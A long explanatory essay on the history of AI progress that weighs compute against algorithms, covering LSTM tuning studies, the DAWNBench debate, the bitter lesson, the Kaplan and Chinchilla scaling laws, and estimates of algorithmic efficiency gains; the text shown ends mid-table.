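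*LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one change. The networks were tested on classifying the sounds in recorded speech, reading handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. A network's results also depend on settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. To compare the designs fairly, Greff and colleagues ran 200 trials with random settings for each combination of design and task, 5,400 in all. A trial took an average of 24.3 hours on one ordinary processor, so the full set took just under 15 years of processor time, or about six weeks on the 128 processors they had.

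None of the eight variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Two simplifications did not make results significantly worse, so they could reduce the computation needed to run the network. Removing either the forget gate, which lets the network erase its memory, or a function that keeps its output within bounds made results significantly worse on all three tasks.

This is good evidence that theory predicts poorly, because eight reasonable changes brought no clear gain and it took thousands of runs to be sure. The study also cast doubt on some common practices. Momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each weight adjustment over into the next, made almost no difference. Adding noise to the inputs, a traditional way to stop a network from memorising its examples, helped a little with speech and hurt on the other two tasks. Greff and colleagues wrote that many practical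 choices rested on experts' intuitions and experience, and they wanted to test some of these by experiment.

The study is weaker evidence that researchers need fast machines to find good designs. Researchers had added the forget gate around 2000, when computers were far slower, and the study's experiments, which took 15 years of processor time, confirmed that they had been right. The study does not show how many worse ideas they had tried first.

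The learning rate alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in results on each task, so a researcher who tried a good new design once, with a poor learning rate, would probably have rejected it. Greff and colleagues also found that the best learning rate hardly depended on the size of the network, so researchers could save effort by finding it on a small network and then using it on a large one.

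Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that published comparisons had gone wrong in this way. They worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and the University of Oxford. They compared the LSTM with two newer designs that had beaten published LSTMs on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. One was the recurrent highway network, which people had designed. The other, called NAS after "neural architecture search", had performed best among thousands of candidates in an automated search.

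Researchers score such models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so a lower score is better. Melis and colleagues gave each design 24 million weights and used an automatic tuner to choose the settings. The table shows the best earlier published result for each design, then the results after tuning on the Penn Treebank and on a second collection of text, Wikitext-2.

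| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, tuned | Wikitext-2, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 62.4 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The highway network had seemed 3.6 points better than the LSTM, but with careful tuning it was 3.9 points worse. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable, so luck does not explain the reversal. They thought the inventors of the highway network had probably tuned their own design more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTMs, which is almost unavoidable when people spend months developing something.

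On a third dataset, where models predict text one character at a time, the older design, the LSTM, did only about as well as the highway network. Both were slightly behind the best published result, probably because Melis and colleagues trained them for about a tenth as long. Their LSTMs also benefited from newer training techniques such as variational dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Without it, the best LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5. So researchers had made real progress since the 1990s, but had credited some of it to the wrong changes.

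The tuner needed about 1,500 trials to find good settings for one LSTM. It used earlier results to choose which settings to try next, much as a researcher with growing intuition would. A grid search, which ignores earlier results, would need 5^6 = 15,625 trials to cover five values for each of six settings, and might still only come close to the tuner's result. On this rough comparison, learning from earlier trials reduces the number needed by about a factor of ten. This gain is far larger than the doubling in the calculation above, although choosing six settings is a much narrower problem than inventing a new design.

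The search behind NAS had also run a great many trials. Its design did well on the Penn Treebank, the dataset used to select it, but fell further behind the LSTM on the other two datasets. Melis and colleagues suspected that the design fitted the Penn Treebank too closely, but did not have enough data to be sure. Running many trials can find designs that score well on the chosen test, but that test may not measure what researchers want.

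Testing 50 ideas on a single task as carefully as Greff and colleagues did would take 10,000 runs, or 200 for each idea, so 50 runs would not be enough to test even one. In practice researchers accept rougher tests, which work well when improvements are large. According to Melis and colleagues, when neural networks first began to replace older language models, the gains were so big that careless comparisons still gave the right answer. Later gains were smaller, and checking them took much more compute. Equally careful comparisons on larger datasets, such as those for machine translation, would have taken far more still.

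### The dispute of 2018 over whether compute was scarce

A contest at Stanford University called DAWNBench suggested that AI researchers were not eager to save compute. They should have been if growing compute was the main driver of progress in AI, as many people thought by 2018.

From October 2017, DAWNBench invited teams to train networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. In the best-known event, they had to reach a set accuracy on ImageNet. The baseline entry took 10 days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, fast.ai, a small group that teaches machine learning, reached that accuracy in 18 minutes for $35. The group's cheapest entry took 30 minutes and cost $14.

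The 18-minute entry was 800 times faster than the baseline. It used 128 chips instead of eight, which accounts for a factor of 16. The remaining factor of 50 came from newer chips and better software. Part of the cost saving came from renting machines at a discount, on the condition that the owner could take them back at any moment.

Comparisons on the same hardware show more clearly how much software contributed. On one type of machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips, training time fell from 15 hours to 3 in four months. On a single Google TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, it fell from 12.5 hours to 2 hours and 44 minutes. The teams mostly used known techniques, such as training on small versions of the images before larger ones and raising the learning rate gradually at the start. But these techniques took work to implement, and the standard software did not include them by default.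 Even the Google team, which wanted to show off Google's own chips, did not have them all at the beginning.

In an online debate late that year, one participant inferred that researchers were probably not short of compute, because they would already have adopted these techniques if slow training had been holding them back. Many researchers also tuned their networks by grid search although better methods existed, which suggested that they had compute to waste. Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, likewise denied that important research required large amounts of compute, and pointed out that researchers had made many fundamental discoveries with little.

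Other participants objected that the contest showed less about software than it seemed to. The 15-hour run on the V100 had used 32-bit numbers, whereas the faster runs used 16-bit numbers for much of the work. The V100 has special circuits for multiplying 16-bit numbers, and one objector thought that using them should by itself make training more than five times faster. The whole fivefold gain could then have come from finally using the hardware properly. The participant who had started the debate agreed that this made the result less impressive, but replied that getting 16-bit training to work had also taken programmers' effort. Training on the TPU, which had used 16-bit numbers from the start, still became 4.5 times faster.

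The objector answered that the first half of the TPU's improvement, from about 12 hours to 6, probably came from cleaning up old code that was poorly suited to the new chip. On this account, hardware changes quickly and each change leaves existing programs inefficient, so software improves fast only because engineers are adapting it to new hardware. The last factor of two is harder to explain this way, because it came from changing the size of the images during training and from a better learning rate schedule, neither of which depends on a particular chip.

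Another objection was that ImageNet had become a small problem. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, had used about 10,000 times as much compute. Researchers who expect to be short of compute choose problems that fit their machines, as Hanson had said of an earlier generation, and they will seem to have plenty of compute for those problems. People working at the largest scale did try to use compute efficiently. For instance, AlphaGo's developers had tuned it with a method that used the results of earlier trials.

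The inference also assumes that people adopt useful speed-ups promptly, and programmers often don't. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer recalls a summer spent simulating a biochemical process. The supervising professor suggested booking time on a supercomputer, but the programmer spent three days making the code about 100 times faster and could then get results in an hour on a laptop. The essay also describes widely used software in which small changes made some calculations more than 1,000 times faster. If such opportunities are common even where people are waiting for results, unused speed-ups are weak evidence of whether compute is scarce.

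Engineering can replace compute to some extent, and researchers choose between them based on price. One participant in the debate had a problem that needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, and could have spent perhaps six months squeezing it into 32. It was easier to spend a few thousand dollars on a machine with 128. With less hardware, that person could still have done the work, but would have finished about six months later.

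The LSTM studies suggest that researchers sometimes lacked the compute to check their results, a shortage that the debate mostly overlooked. Melis and colleagues listed limited computing resources among the reasons why published comparisons were unreliable. The researchers who made those comparisons may not have felt short of compute, since they had enough to train a network and publish a result, but they did not have, or did not use, enough to find out whether the result was true.

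OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) points out that more efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments with the same time and money. A team that cuts training from 15 hours to 3 can run five trials in the time one used to take. AI laboratories now spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If companies were satisfied with the number of experiments they could run, they would presumably spend the savings from faster training on something else.

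### Rare ideas or plentiful failures

As another participant in the debate pointed out, much of the disagreement is about how predictable success is. Some people think good ideas are hard to come up with, but an idea that looks good will probably work. In their view, ideas are the bottleneck, and researchers given a textbook from the future could program its methods and train them straight away. Other people think anyone can list dozens of ideas that might work, but nearly all of them will fail. They see progress as mostly ruling out the bad ideas, which is faster with more compute.

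Running more trials helps a laboratory more when it has many ideas to test. If it has one idea a year, with a 50% chance of working, a machine that can run ten times as many trials barely helps, because there is nothing else to try. But if it has 500 ideas, each with a 2% chance, and can test 50 a year, it can expect one success a year, or ten with the faster machine.

The LSTM results fit the second picture, since researchers had proposed many variants and few helped. But these variants were small changes to an existing design. The LSTM itself may have been the rare kind of idea, one that a thousand random variations on older networks might never have produced. AlexNet fits neither picture well. Its basic design had been available for more than twenty years, but researchers could not see how good it was until they had enough compute and data to train a large version.

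### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, generalised this last point in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In her account, neural networks had little success for decades because ordinary processors were bad at the calculations they need. They began to succeed when researchers started using chips developed for video games.

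Hooker thinks the lottery continues and now favors neural networks. One of her examples is capsule networks, which are meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together but include operations that GPUs and TPUs perform slowly. Researchers who try such a design wait longer for each result, so they run fewer trials and tune it less well. The design may then look worse than a conventional network for reasons that have little to do with the idea.

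Her argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how well the losing ideas would have done on hardware that suited them. Some were surely just bad. Neural networks before 2012 also lacked large datasets, so hardware was not their only limitation. Still, much the same design lost in the 1990s and won in 2012, which is good evidence that whether an idea gets a fair test can depend on the hardware available.

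Success also tends to reinforce itself. Once neural networks worked well on GPUs, chip makers added circuits to multiply tables of numbers even faster, and engineers like those in DAWNBench tuned the standard designs to use them. One participant in the 2018 debate described an alternative that replaces the multiplications in a network with bit shifts, a much simpler operation that can only multiply by powers of two. It seemed far more efficient, and networks that used it could still learn, but switching became harder as engineers put more work into making ordinary training fast.

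Suppose 2% of ideas succeed in each of two lines of research, one conventional and one unconventional. If the conventional line suits the hardware well enough for researchers to run 50 trials, they have a 64% chance of finding something that works. If the unconventional line is so slow that they can run only two, the chance is about 4%. They would probably conclude that the unconventional line was worse, and the lessons from the 50 quick trials would make them even better at the conventional one.

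## From 2018 to 2022: the case for scale and the first attempts to divide the credit

During the 2018 debate about whether researchers were short of compute, OpenAI was measuring how much the largest projects used, and found that the amount had grown far faster than most people realised. Over the next four years, many researchers came to think that scale mattered more than clever ideas, and a few tried to work out how much each had contributed to progress.

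### How fast training runs grew

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI estimated the compute used to train each system by counting operations or by multiplying the hardware's speed by its running time, and checked one estimate against the other where possible. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process an image. Each step counts as two FLOP, and training triples the total because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much calculation as producing an answer. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them, this comes to 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. The hardware method gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP,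 based on two graphics processors running for five and a half days at a third of their top speed. OpenAI hoped its estimates were right to within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the 300,000-fold increase in compute.

Better chips explain only part of the growth. According to OpenAI, it came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars. If chip prices stayed the same and compute grew tenfold a year, a run that used $5 million of hardware would be followed five years later by one that needed $500 billion of it. Carey therefore expected the trend to become unaffordable before long (*Interpreting AI compute trends*, 2018). Growth does seem to have slowed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1× a year, or a doubling about every six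 months, although it covers a broader set of models.

Some of this "training compute" was used for experiments. The total for neural architecture search, the automated method behind the NAS design, includes training 12,800 candidate networks, because its inventors published the search itself as their result. For most other systems, OpenAI counted one run and left out all the trials before it.

The same omission affects OpenAI's list of important results that needed little compute. Training the first Transformer took about 20,000 times less compute than training AlphaGo Zero. The training runs for the paper that introduced Adam, now a standard method for adjusting weights, took less than a seventh as much as AlexNet. These cases show that important ideas don't need large training runs, but the inventors may have made hundreds of small runs that the list leaves out.

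OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling about every two years until 2012, with little sign of the booms and busts in AI funding. That is hard to reconcile with Moravec's history, in which the power available to an AI program did not change from 1960 to 1990. But OpenAI counted only programs that learn, and considered its older figures accurate only to within a factor of ten.

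### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton had spent decades on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had been the most effective "by a large margin".

Sutton argues that this happens because researchers work as if their compute were fixed. It nearly is during a single project, so the best way to improve a program in that time is to build in what people know about the problem. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But the improvements level off, and the added knowledge makes the program more complicated and harder to scale up. Meanwhile compute gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it eventually overtakes the program. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to keep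 improving with more compute.

Suppose that a program full of expert knowledge scores 60 on some test and gains 2 points each time compute doubles, while a general method scores 30 and gains 8. After five doublings both score 70, and after that the general method leads. If compute doubles every two years, catching up takes ten years, and anyone who compares the two at the start will reasonably choose the expert program. At the pace OpenAI measured, catching up takes 17 months.

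Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but about 20 years after chess they lost out to programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and neural networks later used even more. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but have since replaced these with neural networks.

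In his essay, Sutton advises researchers on which ideas to look for. He wants them to stop building in their own discoveries about chess or vision and to develop methods that let a program make such discoveries itself. In the terms used earlier, he prefers scale-dependent improvements. All the winning methods in the essay needed inventions, such as learning from self-play, and more compute would not have helped a Go program that had no good way to use it. People often misread the essay as saying that ideas don't matter. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022), for example, summarises it as crediting progress to cheaper computation instead of human design decisions.

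Sutton lists only winners and leaves out general methods that got a lot of compute and still failed. Japan's Fifth Generation project built fast machines for logical deduction, an extremely general method, and little came of it. So the historical record better supports the claim that the winners used a lot of compute than the claim that methods that can use a lot of compute win. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, also asks which kinds of problem the lesson holds for. Sutton's four cases don't settle that, since two are board games.

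The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. Networks that recognise images use convolution, a design people built in so that the networks can detect an object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that making networks learn this instead would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also design the rest of the network, collect and label the training images, and develop special chips. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including this human work.

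Brooks also thought that networks suffered from what their designers had left out. One network, trained for self-driving cars, mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Humans don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. Brooks doubted that tens of millions of images were enough for a network to learn how an object's real colour relates to the colours in a photograph.

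Sutton and Brooks disagree less about convolution than they seem to, because Sutton lists it among the few built-in ideas that modern networks keep. From 2020, vision transformers performed very well without most of that structure when they had enough data and compute. Their success supports Sutton's view, although the Transformer is itself a human design, which favors Brooks's.

Brooks had a stronger argument about hardware. Sutton calls the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for his lesson, and Brooks objected that Moore's law was slowing down. Even at its traditional pace, Moore's law would have supplied only about 3 of the 18 doublings that OpenAI measured between 2012 and 2018. Most of the rest came from using more chips for longer, so since 2012 the lesson has depended on people's willingness to spend money.

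### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Sutton's argument was historical, so it could not be used to predict what a company would gain from ten times the compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated this gain for Transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a model with a perplexity of 20 has a loss of about 3.

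The loss followed simple formulas called power laws. For a model with N weights and plenty of data, it was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

A similar formula, with an exponent of 0.095, held for the number of tokens when the model was large enough. For total compute, split as well as possible between model size and data, the exponent was 0.050. Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The returns diminish steeply but regularly, and the trends held over several orders of magnitude.

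Kaplan and colleagues found that the proportions of a network hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is limited evidence that scale matters more than design, because they mostly varied the proportions of a single design, the Transformer, which researchers had already selected because it worked well.

OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out later in 2020, had 175 billion weights, over 100 times more than the largest model in that study. It was better than its predecessors at a wide range of tasks, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Training it took about 40,000 times as much compute as training the first Transformer, an idea that had needed very little compute to test.

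In a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, described how GPT-3 changed his view of computing power. Around 2011, he recalled, progress had seemed to depend on better algorithms, and he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. In GPT-3 he saw something that would keep getting better at many practical tasks if someone simply trained a bigger one. He now knew exactly what he would do with ten times the compute, and he would then ask for more. He thought better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity", at least for the time being.

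This is one person's recollection, more than a decade later. Krizhevsky's team found a very good use for extra compute in 2012, so perhaps the opportunity was already there in 2011 and most people didn't see it. Either way, the recollection suggests that compute and methods are what economists call complements, because the value of compute depends on having a method that can use it. GPT-3 made compute look like the bottleneck because researchers had already found such a method.

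### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models learn more from each token, and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

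Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training over 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights. In one set of experiments, they trained models of different sizes with each of nine fixed compute budgets. Small models couldn't learn enough and large ones were trained on too little text, so the best size was in between. The best size grew roughly as the square root of compute, so with ten times the compute, the model and its training data should each be about 3.2 times larger.

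They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little training data. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues found (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula shows that Gopher had too little training data for its size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher.

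| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

Limited data hurt Gopher four times as much as limited size did. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, over 7 points more than Gopher. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. Switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's therefore made training more efficient.

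Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in how Hoffmann's team had fitted the formula. Their corrected constants make Chinchilla's predicted advantage a little over half as large. But the advice to increase model size and data equally has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) lists other teams that reached it independently, one of which found that better data requires fewer tokens per weight.

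Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of its length. Measurements taken partway through a long run therefore made training on less data look worse than it was, because the learning rate had not yet come down. Kaplan's models were also much smaller.

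Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a more mundane cause in how Kaplan's team counted a model's weights. The team left out the "embedding" weights, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. These are a tiny share of a large model but can be most of a small one. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million other weights has about 5.7 million in all, and one with 100 million others has about 122 million. Kaplan's method would count this as 100-fold growth, although the whole model has grown only 21-fold. As a result, the best model size appears to rise much faster with compute than it does.

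To check this, Pearce and Song trained five tiny models. The best size grew as C^0.49 when they counted all the weights and as C^0.74 when they left out the embeddings, close to the results of the two original studies. Changing the learning rate schedule had only a small effect, in the opposite direction from the one Hoffmann's team had suggested. Their largest model had under 5 million weights, so the experiment doesn't settle how the schedule affects large models, but their simulation of Kaplan's full range of sizes also supports the counting explanation.

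This episode shows that small experiments can be very valuable if researchers know how to extrapolate from them, which they may only learn from somewhat bigger experiments. Hoffmann's nine budgets all used less than 1% of Gopher's compute, and the results correctly showed how to train a better model at full scale. Kaplan's experiments were small too, but several companies spent large training budgets on models that were too big, partly because of a seemingly harmless choice about what to count. Researchers have not yet settled on the best formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both laws, and on one large collection of training runs it predicts the loss of bigger models with about a third of the error of Hoffmann's formula, though it is hardly better for the most distant predictions.

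### The 44-fold fall in the compute for AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute better methods need to reach a given result, whereas scaling laws describe how a given method's results change with more compute. As their target, they chose AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained 15 publicly available networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and calculated the compute each needed to reach that accuracy by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images it had processed by that point.

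By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Some networks learned from fewer passes through the images, and others used less compute per pass.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
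| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet, for example, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took more than twice as much compute.

The figure of 44 depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have made the reduction 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also gave the newer networks a smoother learning rate schedule than AlexNet's, which often improved their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They counted only the final run, but EfficientNet's design came from an automated search, so some of its efficiency came from experimental compute that the comparison leaves out.

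Hernandez and Brown compared the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, which would have made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same period. Measured in doublings, that gives algorithms 61% of the credit. They also estimated that effective compute in the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, which is the 300,000-fold growth in training compute times a 25-fold gain in efficiency. By the same measure, compute gets 80% of the credit for that growth. Both calculations are correct, but the 61% figure compares better algorithms only with cheaper chips, while the 80% figure also counts companies' spending on using more chips.

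Other tasks showed faster gains over shorter periods. According to OpenAI, the Transformer beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. These examples probably overstate the typical rate because they are successes that people had reason to notice.

Hernandez and Brown remarked that efficiency also makes experiments cheaper, so better algorithms could lead to still better ones, much as faster chips do. This works only if researchers keep experimenting at the old scale. If they always want to test ideas on the largest models, the savings go into bigger runs.

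### Erdil and Besiroglu's split

A measurement like this depends heavily on the chosen standard. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a little more compute, so newer methods don't look much better. If the target is hard, the old method might need an astronomical amount of compute or never get there at all. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the compute required for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, and for 88% every 0.7 months. (They counted only the network's top guess, on which AlexNet scored about 63%.)

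They therefore used the published results of 124 vision models instead of a single target. They modeled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with effective compute and the other with effective data. Effective compute depends on the model's training compute and its year of publication, and effective data depends on the number of training images and the year. If a model from 2018 is more accurate than a model from 2014 with the same compute and data, the difference is attributed to better algorithms. "Algorithms" therefore covers anything that improved over time other than compute and data.

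Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Efficiency would grow about tenfold a year at the fast end of that interval and 1.4-fold at the slow end. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies well inside it. Erdil and Besiroglu thought their own estimate was faster partly because AlexNet's accuracy is such an easy target. They also thought that running old networks with modern software, as Hernandez and Brown did, might hide some of the progress.

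Epoch AI, where both of them worked, summed up the division of credit as roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. The shares vary a lot with the models one compares:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 date from the mid-2010s, and the two vision transformer (ViT) models date from the 2020s. Algorithms contributed more in the early years, while compute and data contributed more later.

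To get these shares, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values. Suppose a bigger computer alone would add 10 points to a test score, a new algorithm alone would add 2, and both together would add 20. The credit each one gets depends on which comes first.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute first | 10 | 10 |
| Algorithm first | 18 | 2 |
| Average | 14 | 6 |

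The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all possible orders, so compute gets 14 points and the algorithm gets 6. With three inputs, there are six orders to average.

The Shapley rule is attractive because it treats all inputs alike and its credits always add up to the total. Mathematicians have shown that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of such conditions, but it is still a convention. In the example, the two inputs would add 12 points separately, and the other 8 appear only when they are combined. The rule gives each input half of those 8, but no experiment could show that this division is right, because removing either input loses all 8. The relevant figure is 10 points for someone who wants to know what the bigger computer would have achieved by itself, and 18 for someone who wants to know how much the field would have lost without it.

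The more the inputs reinforce each other, the more the convention matters. If both together added 100 points, the convention would credit 54 to compute and 46 to the algorithm, although the algorithm alone would still add only 2. A nearly equal split therefore doesn't show that either input would have achieved much without the other.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large runs, so their estimates could not detect an algorithm that works only at large scale. They describe two experiments by Karpathy that suggest such algorithms exist. Karpathy added modern techniques to LeCun's 1989 network and cut its error rate by more than half without extra compute or data, so those techniques would have been useful in 1989. But a miniature vision transformer performed badly with the same compute, because it needed the computers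 of thirty years later.

Shapley values also leave out compute's indirect influence through experiments. If researchers in the example discovered the algorithm through trials on the bigger computer, they would have gained none of the 20 points without it, but compute's Shapley value would still be 14.

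## From 2022 to 2026: how fast language models became cheaper to train

Training a language model to a given standard takes far less compute every year, but researchers disagree widely about how much less. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will be able to restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates ranging from 3× to 60× a year. Over five years, a gain of 3× a year compounds to 243×, and a gain of 60× a year compounds to nearly 800 million×.

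Most of these estimates come from one of two methods. One is to choose a level of performance and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. The other is to fit a formula to many models of different dates and sizes, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for computer vision.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Besiroglu, Erdil, Anson Ho and their co-authors applied the formula-fitting method to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three long-used tests, the Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles. For about 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, they also knew the size and the amount of training data. The largest used over 100 million times as much compute as the smallest. The main analysis included at most three models from any one paper, to avoid counting a team's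 near-identical models many times.

Their formula starts from Hoffmann's scaling law, in which a model loses accuracy from having too few weights and from having too little training data. They let both losses shrink with the date of publication:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N and D are the numbers of weights and tokens, as before, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b show how fast better methods reduce each kind of loss. The formula omits Hoffmann's constant E, the unavoidable loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and including it hardly changed the result.

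Suppose that two models have the same number of weights and are trained on the same number of tokens, but the second came out a year later and its loss from limited data is 20% lower. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28, the older method would need 1.25^(1/0.28), or about 2.2 times as much data, to match it. If the loss from limited size is also 5% lower, the older method would need about 1.2 times as many weights, using Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the two factors multiply, and the older method would need about 2.6 times as much compute. Real models rarely have the same size and amount of data, so the fit uses the scaling law to correct for the differences and chooses the constants that best predict all the models together.

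The team estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval from 1.8× to 6.4×. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The team found no strong evidence that progress had sped up or slowed down.

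Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. This total is much less certain than the annual rate, because small differences compound. If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, the gain over nine years is about 22,000×, but if it halves every 8.4 months, the gain is only 7,400×. The ends of the confidence interval give about 190× and 17 million×. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×, because observing one would have required training a 2014 model with an enormous amount of compute in 2014.

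Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Measured in doublings, compute contributed about 58% of the increase. The team also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in perplexity, and attributed 60 to 95% of it to larger models and more data, and the rest to better methods. For example, greater scale accounts for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3. It accounts for 95% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 a year later, which makes sense because GPT-2 was a much larger model of the same general type. These shares are for predicting text, and compute's share could be quite different for answering questions or writing programs.

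### Tracking the least compute for a fixed level

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) applied the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher used estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and measured performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model in the data to score above 20 on this index. By the end of September 2025, 51 models had done so. After GPT-4, seven of them set a new record for the least training compute, the last one in July 2025. On a logarithmic scale of compute, a straight line through GPT-4 and these seven falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, or about 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025.

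Scher repeated this for other scores:

| Minimum score | Record-setting models | Fall in compute per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
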